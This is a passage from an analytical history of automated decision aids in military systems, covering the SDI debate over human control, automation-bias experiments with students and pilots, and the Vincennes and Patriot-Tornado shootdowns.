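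Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, since he would at least "be on line all the time". Tsongas then asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. "I certainly haven't," Keyworth said. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether an error might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack, starting with a mistake by the president. Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

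Accounts differ on the wording of Biden's answer. In the newspaper's version, Biden told Cooper, "You've convinced me that I don't want you running this program." Roland and Shiman write that Biden said he did not want the program "in the hands of a man like you". They also report that Cooper had dismissed the senators' question as hypothetical, called Tsongas's argument spurious and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival".

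Ornstein and colleagues concluded that Cooper believed computers could take over critical decisions and correct faults in human judgment. This is a fair reading of his remark, but it is a lot to infer from one interruption in a quarrel. Cooper may have meant only that better warning would keep a president from being misled. On either reading, he did not answer Biden's question about what would happen if the system was wrong.

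The program under discussion was missile defense, not Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper privately opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative and did not expect its technologies to succeed in his lifetime, but tried to support it loyally before the committee. The hearing is good evidence that officials would accept a computer's decision when there seemed to be too little time for a human one, but poor evidence about the Pilot's Associate or the carrier system, whose users usually had more time.

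Tsongas had good reason to press. He and Senator Larry Pressler had requested Carter's paper, which came out the same month. In it, Carter wrote that a human would have no more than a minute to decide and concluded that the defense would probably need to activate itself.

### What a person would still decide

Congress responded with an amendment to the defense authorization bill for 1988 that required people to initiate the firing of any strategic defense. Congressional aides called it the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch". Abrahamson assured Bumpers that it did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans, because "Man will make the final engagement decision." At the time there was hardly a design to check that assurance against. Dale Seastrom, who managed such work at Ford Aerospace, told The Christian Science Monitor that to his knowledge "virtually no work" had been done on how people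 would control the system.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that designers were considering human intervention at four points. A person might put the system on alert, release its weapons, switch a malfunctioning computer to a backup method, or choose tactics for the last stage of the battle.

The alert decision gave people the most time. They could spend minutes or hours on it and use information from outside the system, such as diplomatic reports or troop movements. But once a person had ordered the highest alert, the defense would respond automatically to anything it classified as a threat. That person would have decided, without seeing an attack, that one was likely enough to justify the risk of automatic fire.

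The office gave an example of what the computers might then do. If three or more missiles rose within a minute, the computers would launch interceptors when they detected a fourth. The launch would thus be authorized in advance, subject to a numerical threshold. The threshold would keep the defense from shooting at a single test flight or space rocket. It would also keep the boost-phase weapons from firing at an accidental launch of three missiles, leaving those missiles to later layers of the defense.

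Designers could add a separate decision to release weapons during the attack. The office thought an operator would then have to watch the system continuously during an alert, and would probably need personal authority to fire because there might be no time to call anyone. Pentagon officials similarly told the newspaper that the president might delegate authority to the system's military commander in a crisis. Even then, the commander would be approving the battle as a whole rather than each shot, since launching 1,000 interceptors in two minutes means more than eight a second. The office suggested that a person might instead approve each new kind of weapon as it entered the battle, but warned that even this could reduce performance.

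The choice among modes came later and was narrower. The first stages of an attack would last 20 to 30 minutes, which might be long enough for a commander to see how many warheads were getting through and pick from a list of prepared tactics for the final defense. The commander probably could not change that choice once the final defense began. Switching to a back-up method required someone to notice a fault, and the office expected people to notice only obvious ones, such as interceptors flying in the wrong direction. Existing systems rarely allowed this kind of switch because operators could not interpret the situation fast enough.

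The office did not list a plain veto, with a human on the loop. A veto would give the commander the same 28 seconds as a rule requiring approval. An unsure commander would let the missiles pass to the later layers of the defense if approval were required, but with only a veto would let the system fire, perhaps at a rocket carrying a satellite. Since the defense was supposed to have several layers, requiring approval seems the better rule, unless the later layers depended on the first one thinning out the attack, as planners generally thought they did.

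Every point at which a person could intervene also needed displays, secure communication and extra software, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that these could make the whole system less reliable. In a battle-management report, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association expected that people would make some of the decisions about allocating weapons at first, and that computers would eventually make them.

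How much people should authorize in advance depends on how well they can predict what the machine will do. Carter thought nobody could test the whole defense in a realistic wartime setting, although it would have to work almost perfectly the first time. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argues in support of SDI that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one, so commanders could learn how it behaves by feeding it simulations. Simulations would expose many faults, but not the ones caused by events their designers had not imagined, which were the events that worried the critics.

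### Where the saved seconds go

Within the time budget, decision aids can free commanders to think, as Cooper promised. Suppose detection ends at 30 seconds, the staff needs 20 more to analyze the attack, and the interceptors launch at 58. The commander then has 8 seconds to decide. If an aid does the analysis in 5 seconds, the commander has 23.

But the commander could also fire at 43 seconds and still have only 8 seconds to think. At 8 kilometers a second, the Office of Technology Assessment's example of an interceptor's speed, firing 15 seconds earlier lets the interceptor reach a target 120 kilometers farther away before the target's engines stop. Each satellite then covers more ground and the country may need fewer of them, so an agency with a limited budget has an obvious reason to use the saved time for range.

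An enemy could also shorten the time for a decision by building missiles that burn out faster. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. Cutting the burn from three minutes to 50 seconds would remove 130 seconds from the time available, far more than any decision aid could save on analysis. Carter reported that small, fast-burning missiles would cost two to three times as much per warhead as the MX, so an enemy might decide not to build them, and the defender would keep the time. Ornstein and colleagues assumed that each gain in speed would provoke another, which is plausible but not inevitable.

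Cooper's case is stronger at a fleet headquarters, where the pace is slower. If software cuts the planning of an operation from six hours to one, the admiral may gain five hours, and a hostile fleet cannot cross an ocean five hours faster in response. But it might get its own planning software and start sooner.

A navy could find out whether an aid gave crews more time to decide or only led them to fire sooner by recording when the analysis finished and when the crew fired, in similar exercises before and after installing the aid. If the analysis finished 15 seconds earlier but the crew fired no sooner, they had gained 15 seconds to decide; if they also fired 15 seconds earlier, they had gained none. Standing orders matter too. A crew ordered to hold fire until the last safe moment can use the time saved to think, while a crew ordered to fire when ready is more likely to fire sooner. A test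 that counts only enemy aircraft destroyed cannot show how the crew used the time, and it may favor firing sooner.

The arithmetic doesn't show what people do with the seconds they get. Eight seconds may be enough for an officer who knows which reading to check, while a full minute may be useless to a commander whose only evidence is the satellite data that the computer has already interpreted. The Christian Science Monitor noted that these data would probably not be definitive. Pentagon officials replied that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the commander would normally have seen signs of trouble for days or weeks. Those signs would make it easier to decide quickly, but they would also make any reported attack easier to believe, including a false alarm from a faulty sensor.

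## Experiments on people who work with automated advice

Experiments can show how people use the seconds they have. When DARPA published its plan in October 1983, researchers studying airliners and factories had already described much of the problem, but most of the measurements came later.

### What researchers knew by 1983

Aircraft designers were automating cockpits partly to get rid of human error. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, doubted that this would work. They agreed with the designers that people are bad at watching a machine for rare faults, but they collected examples of accidents that automation had helped to cause.

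In one accident, a twin-propeller airliner had just taken off from Los Angeles when a hydraulic hose broke and set off a device that feathers the propeller of a failed engine, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device is meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine, but it feathered the right-hand propeller although that engine had not failed. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. At Denver, a crew abandoned a takeoff because of a false stall warning, although their airspeed was normal, and ran off the runway. Another crew's ground proximity alarm went off three times during an approach, but they landed anyway, 61 knots too fast, and also ran off the runway.

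Wiener and Curry suspected that how well a crew handles equipment failures depends largely on how reliable the equipment is. A crew expects trouble from equipment that often fails and gets good at handling it. Equipment that fails only occasionally seems highly reliable, and the crew may be unable to cope when it does fail. They also wondered whether "smart" alarms, which would suppress obvious false warnings and rank the rest, might become too complicated for pilots to check, a question that applied even more to DARPA's expert systems.

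Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why it is hard to supervise a reliable machine. Research on watchkeeping had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person stops noticing changes on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect the changes instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

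If engineers install a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the job, the person supervising it has no good standard for rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge called such supervision "an impossible task". The commander in DARPA's carrier example would have faced the same problem when judging the simulation's forecasts.

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from a machine at once has very little information to act on. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and argued that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman made much the same argument about nuclear weapons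 two years later.

### Missed events and false instructions

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of this kind. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

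Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge's needle entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid sometimes wasn't.

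Across 100 events, the aid failed twelve times. In six of these failures, the aid displayed nothing when something happened, such as a needle going into the red. Failing to respond to such an event is an *error of omission*. The students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while those without it missed 3%.

On the other six occasions the aid gave a false instruction, such as telling the student to press the button for a gauge whose needle was in the normal range. Obeying a false instruction is an *error of commission*. The students obeyed 65% of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students obeyed all six.

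The students did not think the aid was nearly perfect. On average, they estimated that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can fail to check a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

The aid did not free their attention either. Students who had it found the work as hard as those who did not, and they were no better at following the target with the joystick. This is slight evidence against Robert Cooper's promise that machines would free commanders to think about larger questions, although following a target with a joystick is not much like thinking about strategy.

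### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows where each group went wrong, using averages from Skitka's report rounded to whole numbers. The students without the aid could not follow a false instruction because they never received one.

| What the aid did | Events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 16 | 5 |
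| Gave no prompt | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| All events | 100 | 16 | 11 |

The aid cut the number of errors by almost a third, but in six of the eleven errors that remained, both the person and the aid were wrong.

Those six errors are the hardest to catch because the operator and the aid agree on them. A supervisor who reviewed every disagreement, and always judged correctly, would review about 11 events and correct five errors but would miss the other six.

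If the operator can't see the aid and the supervisor compares its output with what the operator did, the operator makes 16 errors instead of 11. Almost all of them show up as disagreements, and almost none are left after the review. The supervisor has to review about 28 disagreements, which a fleet staff with an hour to spare could do but a pilot with eight seconds would not have time for.

The students' aid would have passed the kind of test DARPA planned for the Pilot's Associate, with 89 correct responses against 84, although it introduced six new errors.

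### Professional pilots

Professionals might do better than students, who have no training and little to lose. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to computerized cockpits. During a simulated flight, the warning system falsely signaled an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, none of which showed one.

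*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a NASA review of research on people and automation, reports that all of the pilots shut down the engine after a message indicated a fire. Aviation Today reported that in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdown could be defended because an airliner can usually fly on its remaining engines and a real fire requires quick action, but the pilots did not offer that defense.

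Many also remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier and colleagues call this "phantom memory", and it appeared again in a 2001 study of pilots flying alone and in pairs. Two crews in that study left the engine running and correctly reported that there had been no other signs. An investigator who relied on phantom memories after a real accident might wrongly conclude that the crew had checked the evidence.

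Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, whose work the 2017 review describes, timed how long people looked at information that would have exposed a machine's false diagnosis. Some people looked at it and still followed the machine, apparently without taking the information in. An officer may therefore use only one of the two when a warship's screen shows the altitude next to the word "hostile", even after looking at both.

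In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy ran the experiment closest to DARPA's battle management system. They studied pilots using a computer that could suggest changes to a flight plan. When the computer made a suggestion early on, the pilots tended to favor it, even where the program had an inadequate model of the situation and the suggestion was poor. A commander choosing from the carrier system's ranked list would have been in a similar position.

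Some researchers object that this behavior isn't necessarily a bias. Neville Moray and colleagues argued that people should check a machine only as often as its reliability warrants, because checking takes attention away from other tasks. That is reasonable for a busy pilot. Mosier and colleagues reply that airliner equipment is so reliable that pilots who followed this advice would hardly check it at all. The right amount of checking also depends heavily on how much harm a missed fault could do. In a missile system, it could kill everyone aboard an airliner.

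Pilots also sometimes follow a machine because they have orders to. Airlines and regulators may require them to obey a ground proximity or collision warning over other information. A navy could likewise require officers to obey a threat label, and an officer who obeyed a false one would then be following procedure.

### What helped and what did not

If an electronic assistant replaces a pilot's second crew member, the pilot loses a possible check on the machine. Skitka tested whether a second person helps, using the same tasks as before. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The second member of each pair also had to watch for events while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties.

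The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. On average, a crew missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six false instructions. Perhaps a second person with nothing else to do would have noticed more, but combat crews rarely include such a person. The result weakens the objection to smaller crews, at least when the second person watches the same automated display.

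The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students taught that they *could* check the aid obeyed an average of 3.84 of six false instructions, and those taught that they *must* check it obeyed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically reliable. A third group, taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them, obeyed 2.59. This group still obeyed more than 40% of the false instructions, and its training had no effect on missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen also had no effect.

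Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that alarms and training address only some of the causes. They think the word "over-reliance" suggests that users are simply too trusting, which leads organizations to favor training and new procedures. Someone who misses an event when the alarm is silent may have reasoned, correctly in most cases, that silence meant nothing was wrong. Telling that person to be less trusting doesn't help much unless they know what to look at instead.

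Making people answer for their decisions had mixed results. In a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, conditions meant to make some pilots feel accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever condition they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with. If so, a rule that the captain is responsible for every missile may be legally right but do little to make the captain check the label.

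DARPA had put its hopes in systems that explain their advice, and people do like explanations. In one study in the 2017 review, pilots trusted an emergency landing planner most when it showed the reasoning behind its recommendations. But Michael Dorneich and colleagues found that when their system gave its reasons, pilots trusted it more but did not make better decisions. The reasons increased trust when the system's information was poor, for example out of date or irrelevant. When the information was good, pilots trusted the system with or without reasons.

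A safeguard should do nearly the opposite of this. Reasons help a user who compares them with other evidence, but a user in a hurry may be reassured simply because the system gives reasons. In the same research, pilots with a heavy workload tended to accept the system's top-ranked plan even when it lacked important information and was not the best one available.

### When people reject good advice

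People also reject machines that are right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Wiener and Curry credited the ground proximity alarm, which Congress required in 1974, with a dramatic fall in the number of airliners flown into the ground. Yet pilots often denounced it because it gave so many false alarms.

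Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens ran a series of drone simulations, which Mosier and colleagues summarize, to study how different failures of an automated aid affect its users. Participants had to detect faults in the drone with help from an imperfect aid. When the aid gave many false alarms, they started ignoring alarms, including true ones. When it missed many faults, they watched the gauges more closely and neglected other tasks. But they also responded faster to the alarms it did give, which suggests that they weren't verifying them.

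Anyone designing a threat warning for a ship has to choose how much evidence the computer needs before it labels an aircraft hostile. If it needs little, the crew will see many false labels and learn to doubt them all, including the one on a real attacker. Requiring strong evidence reduces the number of false labels, but the crew will probably examine each label less carefully.

People adjust their trust sensibly to some extent. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to find a camouflaged soldier in pictures with the help of an automated aid. Participants relied on the aid more when it was better at the task than they were, and less when it was worse. Other experiments found that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something that looks easy than when it fails at something hard. That could have been a particular problem for expert systems, which might apply thousands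 of specialist rules correctly and then make a mistake that a child would notice. An officer who saw one such mistake might ignore the system's good advice for the rest of the voyage.

Over-reliance and neglect don't cancel out, because they produce different errors at different times. According to the 2017 review, researchers have documented over-reliance among professional pilots more often than neglect. But airliner equipment is extremely reliable, and the test pilots who mistrusted the early associate systems had good reason to.

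### Strike planners, the public and cadets

Few of these experiments involved weapons. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) studied people matching Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions, a task with many constraints to satisfy at once. They expected people to rely on the automation more as time ran short. Participants under time pressure did use it significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change to a statistically significant degree. This only partly supports the fear that time pressure leads people to let an advisory system make the decisions, because people who ask a computer for help more often may still be judging its answers.

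Mary Cummings, the lead researcher, had argued earlier in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that how much to automate is a social and ethical choice as well as a technical one. Full automation is often best for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail. Cummings contrasted these tasks with decisions in changing conditions, which make up most of a fleet commander's work.

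In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied how experience with artificial intelligence affects reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario, received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing and training the adviser was said to have had.

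People with the least background in artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, while those with a little background relied on it too much. This overreliance leveled off among people with more background. The researchers compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course on a new decision aid could be worse than none, because it might move them from suspicion to overconfidence.

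Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft identification experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less prone to distorted judgment. These results give some reason to doubt that the general public is a fair stand-in for military personnel in this task. Horowitz and Kahn had thought it was, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently.

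Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to artificial intelligence may explain this, but they say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also about two years apart, and chatbots became common among students in that time, so the cadets may have had more practice at catching a computer's mistakes. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for which they received a small amount of course credit. It took about 12 minutes and did not require them to fire at anything.

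Still, the result counts against the assumption that officers would defer to machines more than other people do because the armed forces teach obedience or value speed. Kahn and colleagues had considered that possibility. They also cite surveys in which military respondents trusted artificial intelligence in principle but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. But attitudes are weaker evidence than behavior, as the pilots who disapproved of shutting down the engine had shown. Rejecting correct information from a machine is also dangerous, and the researchers count the Vincennes crew's destruction of an airliner as a case of this.

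### From the laboratory to the ship

These figures don't predict how often an officer would fire on the wrong target. The students could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, and a captain at war has nothing like it. Errors could be more common at sea, since people in the laboratory failed to check even when checking was about as easy as it ever gets. They could also be less common, because a captain who follows the computer against a doubtful altitude reading may well be right.

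The students' aid also failed far more often than a navy would tolerate. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in experiments that people with several tasks to do monitor a machine worse when it is consistently reliable than when its reliability varies. Crews might therefore catch a smaller share of a better aid's failures, but that alone doesn't make the better aid more dangerous than a poor one, because fewer failures could still get through in total. The students let through about six of their aid's twelve failures in 100 events. If a better aid failed once in 100 events and nobody ever caught the failure, one error would get through instead of six.

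One difference between expert systems and the machines in these experiments probably favors the critics. The experimenters scattered the aid's failures among ordinary events, so an attentive student soon saw that it could be wrong. An expert system follows hand-written rules, so its failures would tend to cluster in a kind of battle that nobody had foreseen, after its users had watched it perform well through months of exercises.

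## Accidents and false alarms in deployed military systems

Trained crews have also used automated weapons and warnings when they had reason to fear for their lives. The cases here involve the Navy's Aegis air defense system, the Army's Patriot missile and the computers that warned of nuclear attack. They are evidence of how people and automation work together under pressure, but not of whether DARPA's software would have worked, because none of these systems came from Strategic Computing.

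### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian speedboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published his report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report is unusually good evidence because the ship's computers had recorded what the radar measured and which buttons many of the crew pressed, so Fogarty could compare people's memories with the data.

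Much of the case depends on IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ship sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is a military mode. The Airbus replied in Mode III from takeoff until the missiles hit, and its manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II.

The table gives Greenwich time and nautical miles.

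| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, answering in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, still Mode III only | An operator reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its regional commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
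| 6:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, about 11,200 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 6:54 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet; 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | The captain turns the firing key at 6:54:05; the first missile leaves 17 seconds later |

The airliner climbed throughout its flight and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over three miles from the center line. A message the ship sent after the engagement described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. Aegis had recorded an aircraft above 12,000 feet, climbing, at about 380 knots.

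Captain William Rogers made the decision to fire. The rules of engagement let a captain fire in self-defense without asking anyone, but Rogers asked the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree. Less agreed and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers waited because the ship had picked up no radar signals from a fighter. By Fogarty's count, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

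### The Aegis modes and the mode in use

Aegis combines a radar that can track more than 100 targets with the computers that control a ship's weapons. US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) calls it a total weapon system, "from detection to kill". Brookings' *In the Loop* lists four operating modes:

- **Semi-automatic:** people work with the system to judge what to shoot and when.
- **Automatic special:** people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out.
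- **Automatic:** people receive the data, but the system works without them.
- **Casualty:** the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from harm.

Semi-automatic keeps a human in the loop and corresponds roughly to level 6 on McDaniel's scale. The other modes depend on advance authorization.

The US Department of Defense blacked out part of the ship's weapons doctrine and did not name the mode, but the record of button presses strongly suggests it was semi-automatic. One operator tried more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar to the target. The computer rejected the requests because the officer coordinating air defense had not finished authorizing the assignment. That officer kept pressing buttons that produced only an instruction to select a weapon. Three seconds after Rogers turned the key, the officer pressed the correct button, and the operator then pressed another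 to authorize firing. So at least three people had to act before a missile left the ship. The ship's one working close-in gun, a last defense against missiles, was in an automatic mode, but with "hold fire" on.

Aegis also applied if-then rules much like the ones DARPA wanted. One rule labeled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner was far too low and slow to trigger that rule, and no target set off the ship's automatic alerts during the engagement. An operator applied the "assumed enemy" label by hand, under a standing order that covered every aircraft coming from Iran. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, later had that order corrected.

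### What misled the crew

*In the Loop* treats the Vincennes as the most notable case in which the power to override a machine proved irrelevant. The recordings show almost the opposite of automation bias, which would have led the crew to follow Aegis. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Rogers's chief adviser on air defense testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". A glance at the console in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude rising.

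Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are closer to the facts when they count this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. But "rejecting" suggests that the crew considered the information, and some of them never looked at it.

The Navy had an interest in this conclusion. Its own laboratory and the Aegis program office analyzed the recordings, and according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, its leaders had feared for weeks that the tragedy would harm the Aegis program too. But the crew of the Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing and answering in Mode III, so the analysts were probably not covering up a radar fault.

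The false F-14 identification began with a separate IFF display. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the area the device was querying stayed over the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. Unusual atmospheric conditions helped the signal reach the ship. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to one of the large screens, where the human mistake looked like the ship's own data.

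The operator's trust in a single machine reading is the nearest thing to automation bias aboard the Vincennes. But the ship had the means to correct that reading. The tactical information coordinator, who relayed data to the officers, recalled querying the aircraft again and getting only Mode III, yet the coordinator kept calling it an F-14.

As the aircraft came closer, the coordinator reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Fogarty suggested that either the coordinator or the listeners had mistaken range for altitude. That would explain the figure, because ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, heard as thousands of feet, give a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile.

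Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, offers a different explanation in *The Fog of War*. He points out that Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131, the number the Sides had used. The computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending toward its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

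The recordings partly fit this account. They show track number 4474 assigned to an aircraft about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, nearly the same as the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty denied that a track mix-up had occurred, but his only reason was that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, which does not rule out confusion over 4474. But one answer about a distant jet cannot explain why the coordinator kept reporting a lower altitude at each mile. The recorder did not capture what Rogers selected on the captain's console, so it is still unclear whether the account is right.

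The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display, remember it and compare it with the next one. Fogarty wanted the large screens to show altitude and wanted the IFF query area to follow the selected target. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding the words "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

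Poor design made the mistakes easier to make and harder to notice, but some of the crew still had correct altitudes. In radio warnings to the aircraft, the crew gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Within about two minutes of the last warning, other crew members were telling the captain that the aircraft was descending.

**Expectation and stress.** The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. On three of the previous four days, the F-14s had begun patrols at about the hour when the airliner took off. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate Stark by mistake in May 1987, and the Navy had then told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. During the engagement, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and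 loose equipment fell from the desks.

Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty thought that people who were sure of what was happening had unconsciously changed the evidence to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed, so this is more a plausible description than an established cause. Several of the crew also misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, which was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Mosier's airline pilots had similar phantom memories of an engine fire.

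Dotterway (1992), in a thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, looked for explanations in organization rather than stress. Fogarty's findings include several. Rogers had moved an experienced air defense officer to a position beside his own, where the officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. That left the usual coordinator's job to someone who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist thought this change removed a second check on the reports reaching Rogers. The crew's main voice circuit was also overloaded, partly because extra people had joined it.

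The crew's experience was misleading too. Ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, compared with one F-14 patrol a day over the previous week, so before any other evidence came in, an airliner was the better guess. But in the month before the accident, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A sailor judging by those challenges would have been unlikely to think of an airliner.

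The crew's expectations best explain why so many of the errors aboard the Vincennes supported the same conclusion. The displays and the crew's organization help explain why nobody caught those errors. Deference to Aegis explains very little of what happened.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer. Even without the F-14 report, it would still have been "assumed hostile". Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the more serious problem was a rule that treated an aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise, even though there was hardly any time to do so.

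The aircraft's silence was also weak evidence. A busy airline pilot might not be listening to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Each American ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour. According to Cox, the Vincennes never called on air traffic control frequencies.

### Trust in Aegis from a distance

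Some people outside the Vincennes did trust Aegis too much. Cox writes that Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides judged that the aircraft was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its radar gave a better picture than his own. Carlson's testimony, as the US Department of Defense summarized it, is less clear-cut. He recalled judging that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to the Sides, and then turning to another aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew said they had identified an airliner and reported it to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing this.

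According to Fogarty, the regional commander, Less, approved Rogers's intention partly because of confidence in Aegis. Less had no live data link for checking the ship's account.

Carlson and Less trusted Aegis although they could not see its screens. The system had the right altitude and IFF code, but the crew's mistaken version reached Less, backed by Aegis's reputation as an advanced system. The laboratory experiments did not test this kind of deference, because their volunteers saw the automated advice directly. Such deference matters for a fleet commander, who would often receive a decision aid's conclusions through other people.

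### The Patriot and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Caplin (2004), then a junior defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

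The misclassification came from the rules in Patriot's software, which identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent toward the airfield. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The invented warship rule described earlier has the same weakness.

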